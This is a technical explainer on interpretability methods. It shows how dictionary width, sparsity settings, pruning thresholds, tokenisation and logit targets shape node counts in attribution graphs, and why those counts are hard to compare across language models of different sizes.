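# Dictionary width and replacement error when comparing feature circuits across model sizes

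## Feature circuits and what their size counts

A feature circuit is a directed graph that explains why a language model gave a particular output. Most of its nodes are features, which are learned units that each respond to some recognisable property of the text. Its edges show how strongly one node raises or lowers another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives an example from Qwen-3 14B, an open model from Alibaba. Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", the model outputs "an", and the circuit for this output contains features for "accountant" that strengthen features for the article "an".

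Researchers have traced such circuits in models of very different sizes. An obvious way to compare them is by number of nodes, but this depends partly on how the features were learned. Researchers learn the features in a second training run, where they choose how many to learn and how strongly to limit the number active at once. These choices can make node counts differ between two models, so a larger graph for a larger model does not necessarily mean that its computation has more parts.

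### Why single neurons make poor nodes

These language models are transformers, which pass tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every component takes as input and adds its output to. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, in proportions (the attention pattern) that the model computes for each prompt. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. The model computes the logits, a score for each possible next token, from the final residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that because every contribution is additive, any component can influence any later one, not only the next one. The components and their connections are therefore naturally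 represented as a graph.

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes them less useful as circuit nodes. The usual explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. A space of *d* dimensions holds at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more than *d* features must let some directions overlap. Reading one feature then includes interference from others, which stays small as long as few features are active together. Neurons can also be polysemantic without overlap, if the feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. In either case, researchers don't know a trained model's features in advance. Shi and colleagues stress that researchers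 estimate these features and that the estimate depends on the method.

### Three kinds of dictionary

The estimate takes the form of a dictionary, a set of features trained to rebuild activations from a few active members. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give a pair of equations that covers the simpler kinds. For an input activation **x** with *d* dimensions and a target **y**, the dictionary computes

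$$\mathbf{a} = f(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}.$$

The vector **a** has *n* entries, one activation per feature, and most are zero on any given input. The function *f* keeps them non-negative. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest values.

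A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has its own input as the target, so **y** = **x**. It decomposes what the model represents at one place. A per-layer transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so it imitates a step of computation. A cross-layer transcoder also takes in the residual stream at one layer, but each of its features contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the work from the AI company Anthropic that introduced the graphs discussed here, write it as

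$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

A cross-layer feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, but it counts as one feature.

Training minimises a reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$L = \|\hat{\mathbf{y}} - \mathbf{y}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{a}).$$

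For SAEs and per-layer transcoders *S* is often the sum of the activations (the L1 norm). TopK dictionaries need no penalty, since *k* already caps the number of active features. For cross-layer transcoders Ameisen and colleagues sum both terms over layers and use

$$S = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

The tanh function levels off at one, so every strongly active feature adds about the same amount to the penalty, which makes the penalty roughly a count of active features. Researchers choose the coefficient λ, and a higher value results in fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

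Dictionary width is the number of features, either *n* for one layer or the sum over all layers. The expansion factor is the per-layer width divided by the width of the residual stream. L0 is the average number of features active per token, again for one layer or over all layers. Confusing the per-layer and total figures can produce an error by a factor as large as the number of layers. For example, the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer, or about 5.9 million in total for the 36 layers of Qwen-3 4B. For L0, the distinction has become a design choice. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder in which the features that activate at one layer can depend on the values at other layers, so the number of active features may vary between layers.

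### From a dictionary to a graph

A dictionary alone does not explain an output, because many active features do not affect it. To find those that do, researchers build a local replacement model, which is valid for only one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen describe how to build one with per-layer transcoders.

They first run the original model on the prompt and substitute the matching transcoder for each MLP layer. The transcoder's output is not quite right, so at every layer and position they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. This difference is the replacement error, and it enters as a constant. They then freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation steps at the values the model computed on this prompt. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model. Its only remaining nonlinearities are those inside the features,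 and up to that point each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. If *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of a source feature and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* the fixed linear weight from it to a target *t*, the edge between them has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}.$$

Freezing makes these values exact, but the resulting graph shows what attention moved between positions without showing why the model attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens following "(b)", but it omits the step that picked out 1945. A small graph may therefore mean that the important part of the computation happened in the attention patterns.

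The attribution graph of Ameisen and colleagues has four types of node:

- Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt and have no inputs.
- Feature nodes stand for one active feature at one token position, so a feature active on three tokens supplies three nodes.
- Error nodes carry the replacement error at one layer and position. They have outputs but no inputs, since nothing in the dictionary accounts for them.
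- Logit nodes stand for candidate next tokens. Hanna and Ameisen include the fewest that cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines its graphs with only embeddings, features and logits, leaving out the fourth node type, error nodes. Two papers can therefore report node counts for the same prompt that differ by the total number of error nodes.

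### Four numbers that go by the name of size

Before pruning, the size of a graph is mainly the number of active features. Hanna and colleagues note that this number grows linearly with prompt length. It is also proportional to L0. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries for 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable commercial model. The largest dictionaries had an L0 over all layers of 88 for 18L and 235 for Haiku. At those averages, a ten-token prompt would give about 880 feature nodes in 18L and 2,350 in Haiku. This ratio of 2.7 follows from the L0 values alone, without any analysis of what either model computes. Part of the difference comes from how the team set the sparsity penalty, which they held constant across dictionary sizes for 18L and raised with dictionary size for Haiku. They generally aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because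 such graphs had proved readable.

Published counts more often include only the nodes left after pruning, which removes nodes with little influence on the output. These counts depend heavily on the pruning threshold. On one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues kept 236 nodes at their most lenient threshold and 27 at their strictest.

A count for one prompt, pruned or not, describes one prediction. Claims about how a model performs a task, such as two-digit addition, require many prompts, and researchers can combine the results in several ways. Averaging the single-prompt counts gives a typical graph size. The union of the circuits contains every feature that appears in at least one of them, so its size never shrinks as researchers add prompts. Li and Subramani use a consensus threshold, keeping a unit if it appears in at least a share *P* of the single-prompt circuits. Setting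 *P* to 100% gives the intersection, and setting it low enough to keep units that appear in only one circuit gives the union.

In Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Li and Subramani found between 10,700 and 31,100 SAE features per prompt whose activation differed between the prompt and a minimally altered version of it. They kept the top tenth as that prompt's circuit, or roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features. The average task circuit, at a threshold of 50%, had 226, although the model and the dictionary were the same. The single-prompt size also measures little in this design, because they set it as a fixed percentage of the features that differed. They sum a feature's score over token positions, so a feature counts once per prompt, whereas an attribution graph would count it once per token.

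### Units from the architecture, units from a second training run

Circuits can also be made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks instead of features. In this older approach, the architecture fixes the set of nodes, so two groups that study the same model start from the same list. Li and Subramani count 234 nodes in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen-3 4B.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used such units to compare models of different sizes. They defined a circuit as the smallest part of the model that is faithful to its behaviour on a task. They tested faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt, such as one with two names swapped, and searched for the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the model's performance. In the Pythia models, a family trained on the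 same data, the average number of nodes in a circuit rose with model size between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The correlation between node count and model size ranged from 0.6 for choosing a gendered pronoun to 0.9 for completing a date range with a later year.

That correlation is a useful reference point because no dictionary can be responsible for it. The evidence is still modest, since it rests on a handful of models and the averages include early training checkpoints at which the models could not yet do the tasks. Larger models also have more heads available to include. A circuit can grow in absolute terms while taking up a smaller share of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the share of a model's edges used by its circuits mostly falls with size, from 30.9% in Pythia-70m to 2.8% in Pythia-1.4b, although Pythia-1b breaks the pattern at 9.1%.

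Even the total number of features in a model is not fixed, because it depends on the width of the SAEs. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, Li and Subramani's main SAEs contain 425,984 features across all layers, and the wider set they use as a check contains 1,703,936.

Researchers set dictionary width by different rules. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) uses eight times the width of the residual stream for every model, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a training library for cross-layer transcoders, uses a factor of 32. Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders have the same width for Qwen-3 models of every size. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) covers only Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and keeps exactly 128 features active in each layer, while the largest 18L dictionary averages 88 active features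 across all layers combined.

| Source | Model | Dictionary | Features per layer | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* | GPT-2 Small | cross-layer transcoder | 6,144 | 8 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 | cross-layer transcoder | 24,576 | 32 |
| *CLT-Forge* | Llama 3.2 1B | cross-layer transcoder | 65,536 | 32 |
| *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* | Llama-70B | cross-layer transcoder | 65,536 | 8 |
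| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | per-layer transcoder | 131,072 | 32 |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 4B | per-layer transcoder | 163,840 | 64 |

GPT-2 Small appears with two dictionary widths, one four times the other, while a model with about one billion parameters and another with 70 billion have dictionaries of the same width. Width affects the node count because a wider dictionary tends to split a broad feature into several narrower ones, each of which can be a node.

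Suppose a small model A and a large model B each have one dictionary, D<sub>A</sub> and D<sub>B</sub>. A researcher who runs both models on the same prompt with the same pruning gets two node counts, N(A, D<sub>A</sub>) and N(B, D<sub>B</sub>). To attribute the difference to the models, the researcher would want N(B, D<sub>A</sub>), the large model's node count under the small model's dictionary. That count does not exist, because the encoder of D<sub>A</sub> is fitted to A's activations and usually has the wrong number of columns for B's residual stream.

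The researcher can match D<sub>B</sub> to D<sub>A</sub> only by building both with the same rule, and the possible rules conflict. Equal width per layer gives the model with the wider residual stream a smaller expansion factor, while an equal expansion factor gives it more features. Neither rule determines L0. The two *CLT-Forge* dictionaries share an expansion factor of 32 and reproduce almost the same share of the variance in MLP outputs, 0.75 for GPT-2 and 0.746 for Llama 3.2 1B. Mean L0 is 10.0 for GPT-2 and 22.5 for Llama, so the larger model's dictionary has more than twice as many active features per token, whether the mean is per layer or over all layers. The difference could reflect a richer computation in the larger model, but the Llama run also used a sparsity coefficient of 12, compared with 2 for GPT-2, and 1.5 times as many training tokens. One dictionary per model is not enough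 to separate these explanations.

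## How an attribution graph gets its node count

Even with the model, dictionary and prompt fixed, the number of nodes in a published graph depends on how researchers prune it. The standard method, from Ameisen and colleagues, scores every node by its influence and keeps the highest-scoring nodes. Hanna and colleagues implement it for open models in their library circuit-tracer.

### From edge weights to influence

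The first step is to compute the edges. For a feature node, researchers propagate the feature's encoder vector backwards through the local replacement model, which gives the linear effect of every earlier node on that feature. For a logit node, Hanna and Ameisen start from the token's unembedding vector (the direction in the residual stream that raises the token's score) and subtract the average of all unembedding vectors. Every target node needs its own backward pass, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of active features.

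These raw weights can be positive or negative, and their scale differs from node to node. The algorithm replaces each weight by its absolute value and then divides the weights entering a node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. In terms of the edge values *A<sub>s→t</sub>*, the entries of the new matrix **A** are

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u\to t}|}.$$

Each entry is the share of node *t*'s input that comes from node *s*. Because the shares are computed from absolute values, a node that suppresses a feature can rank about as high as one that activates it. If a feature's only incoming edges are +5 and −4, its net input is only 1, but the two source nodes have shares of 56% and 44%. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero, which would give the first node a share of 100% and the second a share of zero. The two conventions can therefore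 give different node counts for the same graph.

A node can also affect the output indirectly, through other nodes. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence matrix **B** adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The term **A**<sup>k</sup> covers the paths with exactly *k* edges. Edges run only from earlier nodes to later ones, so the graph has no loops and the series stops at the longest path. A node's influence is its entry in the logit's row of **B**. If the graph has several logit nodes, the algorithm averages their rows, weighting each by the probability of its token.

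A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backwards from the logit passes through it. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with a probability equal to that input's share. The walk ends when it reaches a node without inputs, which must be an embedding or an error node.

Ameisen and colleagues checked whether this score reflects what happens in the model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in turn and measured how much the output distribution changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the logit did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect of ablation was 0.72. The ranking is therefore a reasonable but imperfect guide to which nodes matter. Near the cut-off, some of the nodes kept probably matter less than some of those removed.

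### A graph small enough to check by hand

An example graph has one token embedding, two features (F1 and F2), two error nodes (one early and one late) and one logit with probability 1. The logit gets 0.5 of its input from F1, 0.3 from F2 and 0.2 from the late error node. F1 gets 0.6 of its input from the embedding and 0.4 from the early error node. F2 gets all its input from the embedding.

| Node | Paths to the logit | Influence | Cumulative share of total |
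|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.6 | 33% |
| F1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 61% |
| F2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 78% |
| Early error node | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.2 | 89% |
| Late error node | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% |

The influences add up to 1.8, although the logit's input totals only 1 unit, because each path contributes once for every node on it. Adding up the probabilities that the random walk passes through each node gives its expected number of steps. The walk ends after one step with probability 0.2, at the late error node, and otherwise after two steps, so its mean length is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. In any attribution graph, the total influence equals the mean length of this random walk.

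### Replacement score and completeness score

Two scores measure how much of the graph comes from interpretable nodes and how much from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at embeddings. With *I<sub>n</sub>* for the influence of node *n*,

$$R = \frac{\sum_{n \in \text{embeddings}} I_n}{\sum_{n \in \text{embeddings}} I_n + \sum_{n \in \text{errors}} I_n}.$$

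In the toy graph this is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.60, which is also the probability that the random walk ends at the embedding.

The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. For every node that has inputs, take the share that comes from features or embeddings, and average these shares with the nodes' influences as weights:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t \left(1 - \sum_{s \in \text{errors}} A_{ts}\right)}{\sum_t I_t}.$$

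The logit's weight is its probability. In the toy graph, the logit has weight 1 and gets 80% of its input from features, F1 has weight 0.5 and gets 60% from the embedding, and F2 has weight 0.3 and gets 100%. The completeness score is (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 1.8 = 0.78.

Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving partial credit, while the replacement score rewards complete explanations. For example, F1 is an interpretable node, so its edge to the logit counts fully towards completeness, but 40% of what flows through F1 has an unknown origin, which lowers the replacement score.

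The mean path length *L* connects the two scores. A walk can meet at most one error node, because it ends there, so the total influence of error nodes is 1 − *R*. Dividing by the total influence gives the share of steps that land on an error node, and therefore

$$C = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{L}.$$

For the toy graph, the formula again gives 1 − 0.4 / 1.8 = 0.78. Both scores depend on path length, which matters when comparing graphs. If the same share of the output traces back to the prompt in two graphs, the one with longer paths has the higher completeness score. If instead every node in both graphs gets 20% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.8 for both, but the replacement score is 0.64 when all complete paths have two steps and 0.41 when they have four.

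Published graphs show the same pattern. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues built one graph with a cross-layer transcoder and another with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features in total. The completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78, while the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The formula gives mean path lengths of about 2.0 and 2.9. A researcher who reported only completeness would conclude that the two graphs explain the output about equally well.

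These scores are sometimes defined differently. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a 2025 paper on labelling features automatically, takes its scores from Neuronpedia, a website where users can build and share attribution graphs. The paper defines both scores to count only features that a user has put into groups. Completeness is the influence-weighted share of incoming edges that start at grouped features, so ungrouped features lower it as error nodes would.

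### Pruning nodes by cumulative influence

The pruning algorithm sorts nodes by influence and keeps them from the top until their cumulative share of the total influence reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default. Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges and colleagues note in a joint report by several research groups that there are two ways to obtain a sparse graph: pruning it, or training the dictionary with a stronger sparsity penalty.

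In the toy graph, the embedding, F1 and F2 together reach 78%, and the next node would bring the total to 89%. The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below the threshold, so it stops at three. Hanna and Ameisen describe their rule as taking the smallest set that reaches the threshold, which here has four nodes. The two rules never differ by more than one node, so the difference hardly matters in a graph with hundreds.

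A larger problem is that the threshold is a share of the summed influence, and this sum depends on path length. Suppose that in a second graph, a chain of three features replaces F2, and the second and third each take all their input from the one before. The output depends on the embedding and the error nodes as before, so the replacement score is still 0.60. But each of the three features has an influence of 0.3, which raises the total from 1.8 to 2.4 and the completeness score from 0.78 to 0.83.

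At a threshold of 0.8, the pseudocode now keeps the embedding, F1 and two of the three features in the chain, which together have 71% of the influence. It prunes the third feature because adding it would bring the share to 83%, above the threshold. The pruned graph has four nodes instead of three, but it explains less because the path through the chain no longer connects the embedding to the logit. If pruned nodes count as errors, the replacement score falls to 0.30, compared with 0.60 after pruning the first graph at the same threshold.

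One missing node would rarely have such a large effect in a real graph, where many paths run in parallel. In any graph, though, an 80% threshold keeps 80% of the summed influence, and the fraction of the model's behaviour this preserves depends on the length and arrangement of the paths. Ameisen and colleagues say that their thresholds only "very roughly speaking" determine the percentage of influence on the logits that pruning removes.

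Path length varies in practice. Ameisen and colleagues measure it slightly differently, averaging only over paths that start at an embedding, which gives 2 for the toy graph. On a prompt about capital cities, the average was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. In the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path consists of seven steps through Copenhagen features alone.

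The paper suggests repeated amplification as a cause. In many models the residual stream grows exponentially in magnitude from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information for later layers to use it. Per-layer transcoders represent each round of amplification with a separate feature, and all of these features can appear in the graph. A deeper model has more layers in which this can happen, so its graphs may have longer paths and more nodes even if it performs no additional steps of reasoning. The path lengths above come from one model and do not test this.

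### How much the threshold changes the count

Ameisen and colleagues pruned one prompt's attribution graph at four thresholds. In that prompt, the model completes the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group". Their completeness scores for the pruned graphs count the removed nodes as errors.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
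| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Changing the setting from its default to 0.9 multiplies the node count by 2.5. By comparison, the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 2.7 times as many active features per token as the largest for 18L. A modest change of setting can therefore affect the node count about as much as switching from a small research model to a commercial one.

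Raising the threshold also brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 28 nodes and 12 points of completeness, whereas going from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 99 nodes and only 4 points. The count mostly reflects a few strong nodes at low thresholds and the number of weak nodes at high ones. If a larger model had as many strong nodes as a smaller one but many more weak ones, the ratio between their counts would depend on the threshold. Plotting node count against score, as Ameisen and colleagues also do, avoids having to choose a single threshold.

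The theory gives no reason to prefer a particular pruning threshold. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they set them by hand, balancing how well the graph preserves important paths against how easy it is to read. Researchers also adjust the threshold from graph to graph. Hanna and colleagues link to interactive versions of two case-study graphs for Gemma 2 2B, and the links use a pruning threshold of 0.6 for the graph about the capital of Texas and 0.7 for the one about a Spanish sentence. Such adjustments are harmless when the goal is to understand a single prompt, but they would be a serious flaw in a comparison of model sizes, because a researcher who tunes each graph until it is readable will find graphs of similar size in every model.

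The same threshold can also keep different amounts of influence, because papers differ in what they include in the total. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses a threshold of 0.95 but sums over features only, leaving out embeddings and error nodes. This typically reduces 600–5,000 features to 200–700. In the toy graph, features have 0.8 of the total influence of 1.8, so the same percentage of the feature total would be less than half as much influence.

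Even when the thresholds and the definition are the same, pruning reduces graphs by different factors. Ameisen and colleagues report that their defaults typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) applied the same thresholds to a 14-turn conversation with an open 7-billion-parameter model. Pruning reduced their graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300, a factor of less than 6, and from 10.4 million edges to about 110,000, a factor of roughly 95. Their features describe whole conversational turns at four layers, so the graphs are not directly comparable, but the example shows that no standard factor converts between pruned and raw counts.

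### Pruning edges

After removing nodes, the algorithm prunes the edges between the remaining ones. It recomputes the normalised shares and the influences on the smaller graph, then scores each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it enters. It keeps the highest-scoring edges up to a second threshold, usually 0.98. A node can lose all its outgoing edges in this step, so the node count may be lower afterwards. Any report of a node count should therefore include the edge threshold, which varies. The usage example in Hanna and colleagues' paper sets it to 0.95.

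Pruning removes both error nodes from the toy graph, so recomputing the shares makes F1 appear to take all its input from the embedding. Scored on its own, the pruned graph would have a replacement score of 1. Counting pruned nodes as errors keeps the score at 0.60.

The diagrams in papers are usually even smaller than the pruned graph, because researchers select nodes from it by hand and group them. Ameisen and colleagues leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that detect that a prompt is a maths problem, and they deliberately do not score the result. The number of boxes in such a diagram therefore does not measure circuit size.

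### Prompt length and tokenisation

Pruning starts from the set of active features, which grows with the number of tokens. In an example from Der and colleagues, 128 features are active per token at each of four layers, so a conversation of 250 tokens in ten turns produces about 128,000 candidate nodes. If the features describe whole turns instead of tokens, the same model and conversation produce about 5,000.

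Two models can also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. The tokeniser of 18L marks capital letters with a special "Caps Lock" token, so an acronym takes up a position it might not need in another model. Comparing models within one family avoids most such differences, but the wording of the prompt still matters. Hanna and Ameisen put a completed example sentence before each of their "a/an" prompts, because the models otherwise did not recognise the task. These examples, which they drew at random, add tokens and therefore nodes. Node counts before pruning are roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a fair comparison needs the same token sequence for every model, or at least node counts per token.

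### The number of target logits

By default, circuit-tracer includes the fewest logit nodes that cover 95% of the next-token probability, up to ten, so their number depends on how concentrated that probability is.

When Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model assigned 44% to "Austin", 8% to "not", 5% to "the" and about 4% each to "Texas" and "Fort". The next five tokens can add at most 18%, so the top ten total less than 83% and the graph has ten logit nodes under the default rule. A more capable model that assigned 96% to "Austin" would have one logit node. Its graph would include only what supports "Austin", while Gemma's would also include whatever supports "not" and "the". Because the algorithm weights logits by probability, unlikely tokens add little influence, but the features that support them are still ranked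 with the rest.

A larger model could have a smaller graph just because it is more certain of the answer. To avoid this, circuit-tracer users can trace back from a function of the logits, such as the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a", so that every model has the same target.

### Limits on the number of attributed nodes

Each node requires a backward pass, and the matrix of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so a long prompt quickly exhausts the available time and memory. In such cases, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph adaptively. They start at the logits, estimate which nodes have the most influence, compute the inputs of those nodes, and repeat until they have processed a set number of nodes. The default limit in circuit-tracer is 7,500 feature nodes, according to the PyPI page for one release of the package, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for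 language model interpretability*. Hanna and Ameisen use the same limit for Qwen-3.

The limit affects models at different prompt lengths. A prompt would reach 7,500 nodes at 32 tokens with 235 active features per token, as in the largest Haiku dictionary, and at 85 tokens with 88, as in the largest 18L dictionary. For prompts between 32 and 85 tokens, such a limit would reduce the Haiku graph but not the 18L graph. Beyond 85 tokens, both graphs would have 7,500 feature nodes before pruning, so the raw count would no longer reflect the difference in active features.

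The scores also depend on what happens to the features beyond the limit. Ameisen and colleagues count unexplored nodes as errors when they estimate influence. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, merges features found but not expanded into "truncation-error" nodes, so that the inputs of each node still add up correctly. If the limit in the toy graph allowed only one feature, F2 would become part of the error, and the replacement score would drop from 0.60 to 0.30. If the software instead discarded F2 and renormalised the rest, the score would be 0.43. Someone who saw only the score would mistake either drop for replacement error, even though the quality of the dictionary had not changed.

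Hosted tools can impose stricter limits. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site restricted prompts to 64 tokens when it added Qwen-3 4B to its graph builder. Graphs built there under that limit provide no data on node counts for longer prompts.

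## How dictionary width changes the count

When a researcher trains a wider dictionary but keeps the model, prompts and pruning settings fixed, some of the additional features capture things the narrower dictionary missed. Others are more specific versions of features it already had, an effect called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) cites an early example. A feature for base64, an encoding that writes binary data as plain characters, split into three in a wider dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

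Wider dictionaries do not always give larger circuits, because feature splitting can reduce the number of features active at once.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours splitting

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) explains the incentive with two Boolean properties, A and B. The model adds a vector **v**<sub>A</sub> to its activations when A holds and **v**<sub>B</sub> when B holds, so the possible activations are zero, **v**<sub>A</sub>, **v**<sub>B</sub> and their sum. A dictionary with one feature per property reconstructs all four perfectly. Its average L0 is *p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>, where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities that A and B hold.

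A dictionary with three features can do equally well. One feature stands for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both together, with **v**<sub>A</sub> + **v**<sub>B</sub> as its direction. At most one of them is active on any input, so

$$L_0 = (p_A - p_{AB}) + (p_B - p_{AB}) + p_{AB} = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}.$$

If properties A and B each hold on 20% of tokens and occur together on 10%, a dictionary with one feature for each property has an L0 of 0.4. A three-feature dictionary for the same model, with features for A alone, B alone and both together, has an L0 of 0.3. The three-feature dictionary has the lower L0 if A and B ever occur together, even if they are statistically independent. Its reconstruction is no worse, and the usual training loss has no term for the number of features in the dictionary.

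An L1 penalty, which sums activations instead of counting them, creates the same preference. If **v**<sub>A</sub> and **v**<sub>B</sub> are perpendicular and have length 1, producing **v**<sub>A</sub> + **v**<sub>B</sub> takes a total activation of 2 with two separate features, but only √2 (about 1.41) with a single feature that points along the sum.

Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary has six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A wider one can have nine features, one for each coloured shape, with only one active at a time. Adding a third property with three values would require nine separate features or 27 combined ones. In practice, the dictionary's limited width prevents training from using a combined feature for everything. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose penalising width by minimising description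 length instead of L0.

### How far splitting can go

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) asks whether splitting would ever stop if width were unlimited. The analysis assumes an idealised dictionary with an L1 penalty, feature directions of length 1, and non-negative activations that can be set freely for each data point.

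Take a data point that activates two features with different directions **w**<sub>1</sub> and **w**<sub>2</sub>, at strengths *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>. A new feature pointing along *z*<sub>1</sub>**w**<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>**w**<sub>2</sub> could replace both for this data point. The reconstruction would be identical, and the penalty would be lower because

$$\|z_1\mathbf{w}_1 + z_2\mathbf{w}_2\| < z_1 + z_2.$$

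The same replacement works for every other data point, so if the dictionary is wide enough, there is a globally optimal solution with one feature per data point. Dorrell traces this result to work on matrix factorisation from 2008. For *N* data points, a width of *N*(*N* + 1)/2 is enough to make the problem convex, so every local optimum is also a global one.

Real dictionaries are far from this limit. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million tokens, and the widest has 98,304 features. One feature per data point would require a dictionary about 3,000 times as wide. Still, the theorem shows that nothing in the objective keeps features from becoming narrower than the model's own concepts. At the limit, every token would activate exactly one feature in each layer, so the number of active features would depend only on the number of tokens and layers.

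Splitting can stop earlier if the data have a simple shape. Data points on the same ray from the dictionary's bias vector can share a feature, since they differ only in strength, and points very close to the bias need no feature. When Dorrell trained a 30-feature dictionary on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, only four features became active, one for each arm. A quantity that varies along a single line needs at most two features, however wide the dictionary is. Language model activations vary in many more directions, so splitting probably stops only at much larger widths for them. The theory also covers only the idealised L1 objective, whereas many circuit studies use TopK or JumpReLU dictionaries.

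Ayonrinde and colleagues found the same tendency at ordinary widths when they compared dictionaries with equal reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The narrow dictionaries, with many active features, learned small fragments of digits, while the wide and very sparse ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. Dictionaries between these extremes learned features resembling pen strokes, which several digits can share.

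### Feature absorption

Splitting can also leave a general feature inactive on some of the cases it should cover, because a specific feature activates on them instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this feature absorption.

They demonstrated it in a toy model with four perpendicular feature directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each. When the four occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder with four features recovered them exactly. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0. The autoencoder learned one feature that fired when feature 0 occurred without feature 1, and another whose direction was the sum of the directions of features 0 and 1. This lowered the combined L0 of the two learned features from 0.30 to 0.25 without any loss in reconstruction.

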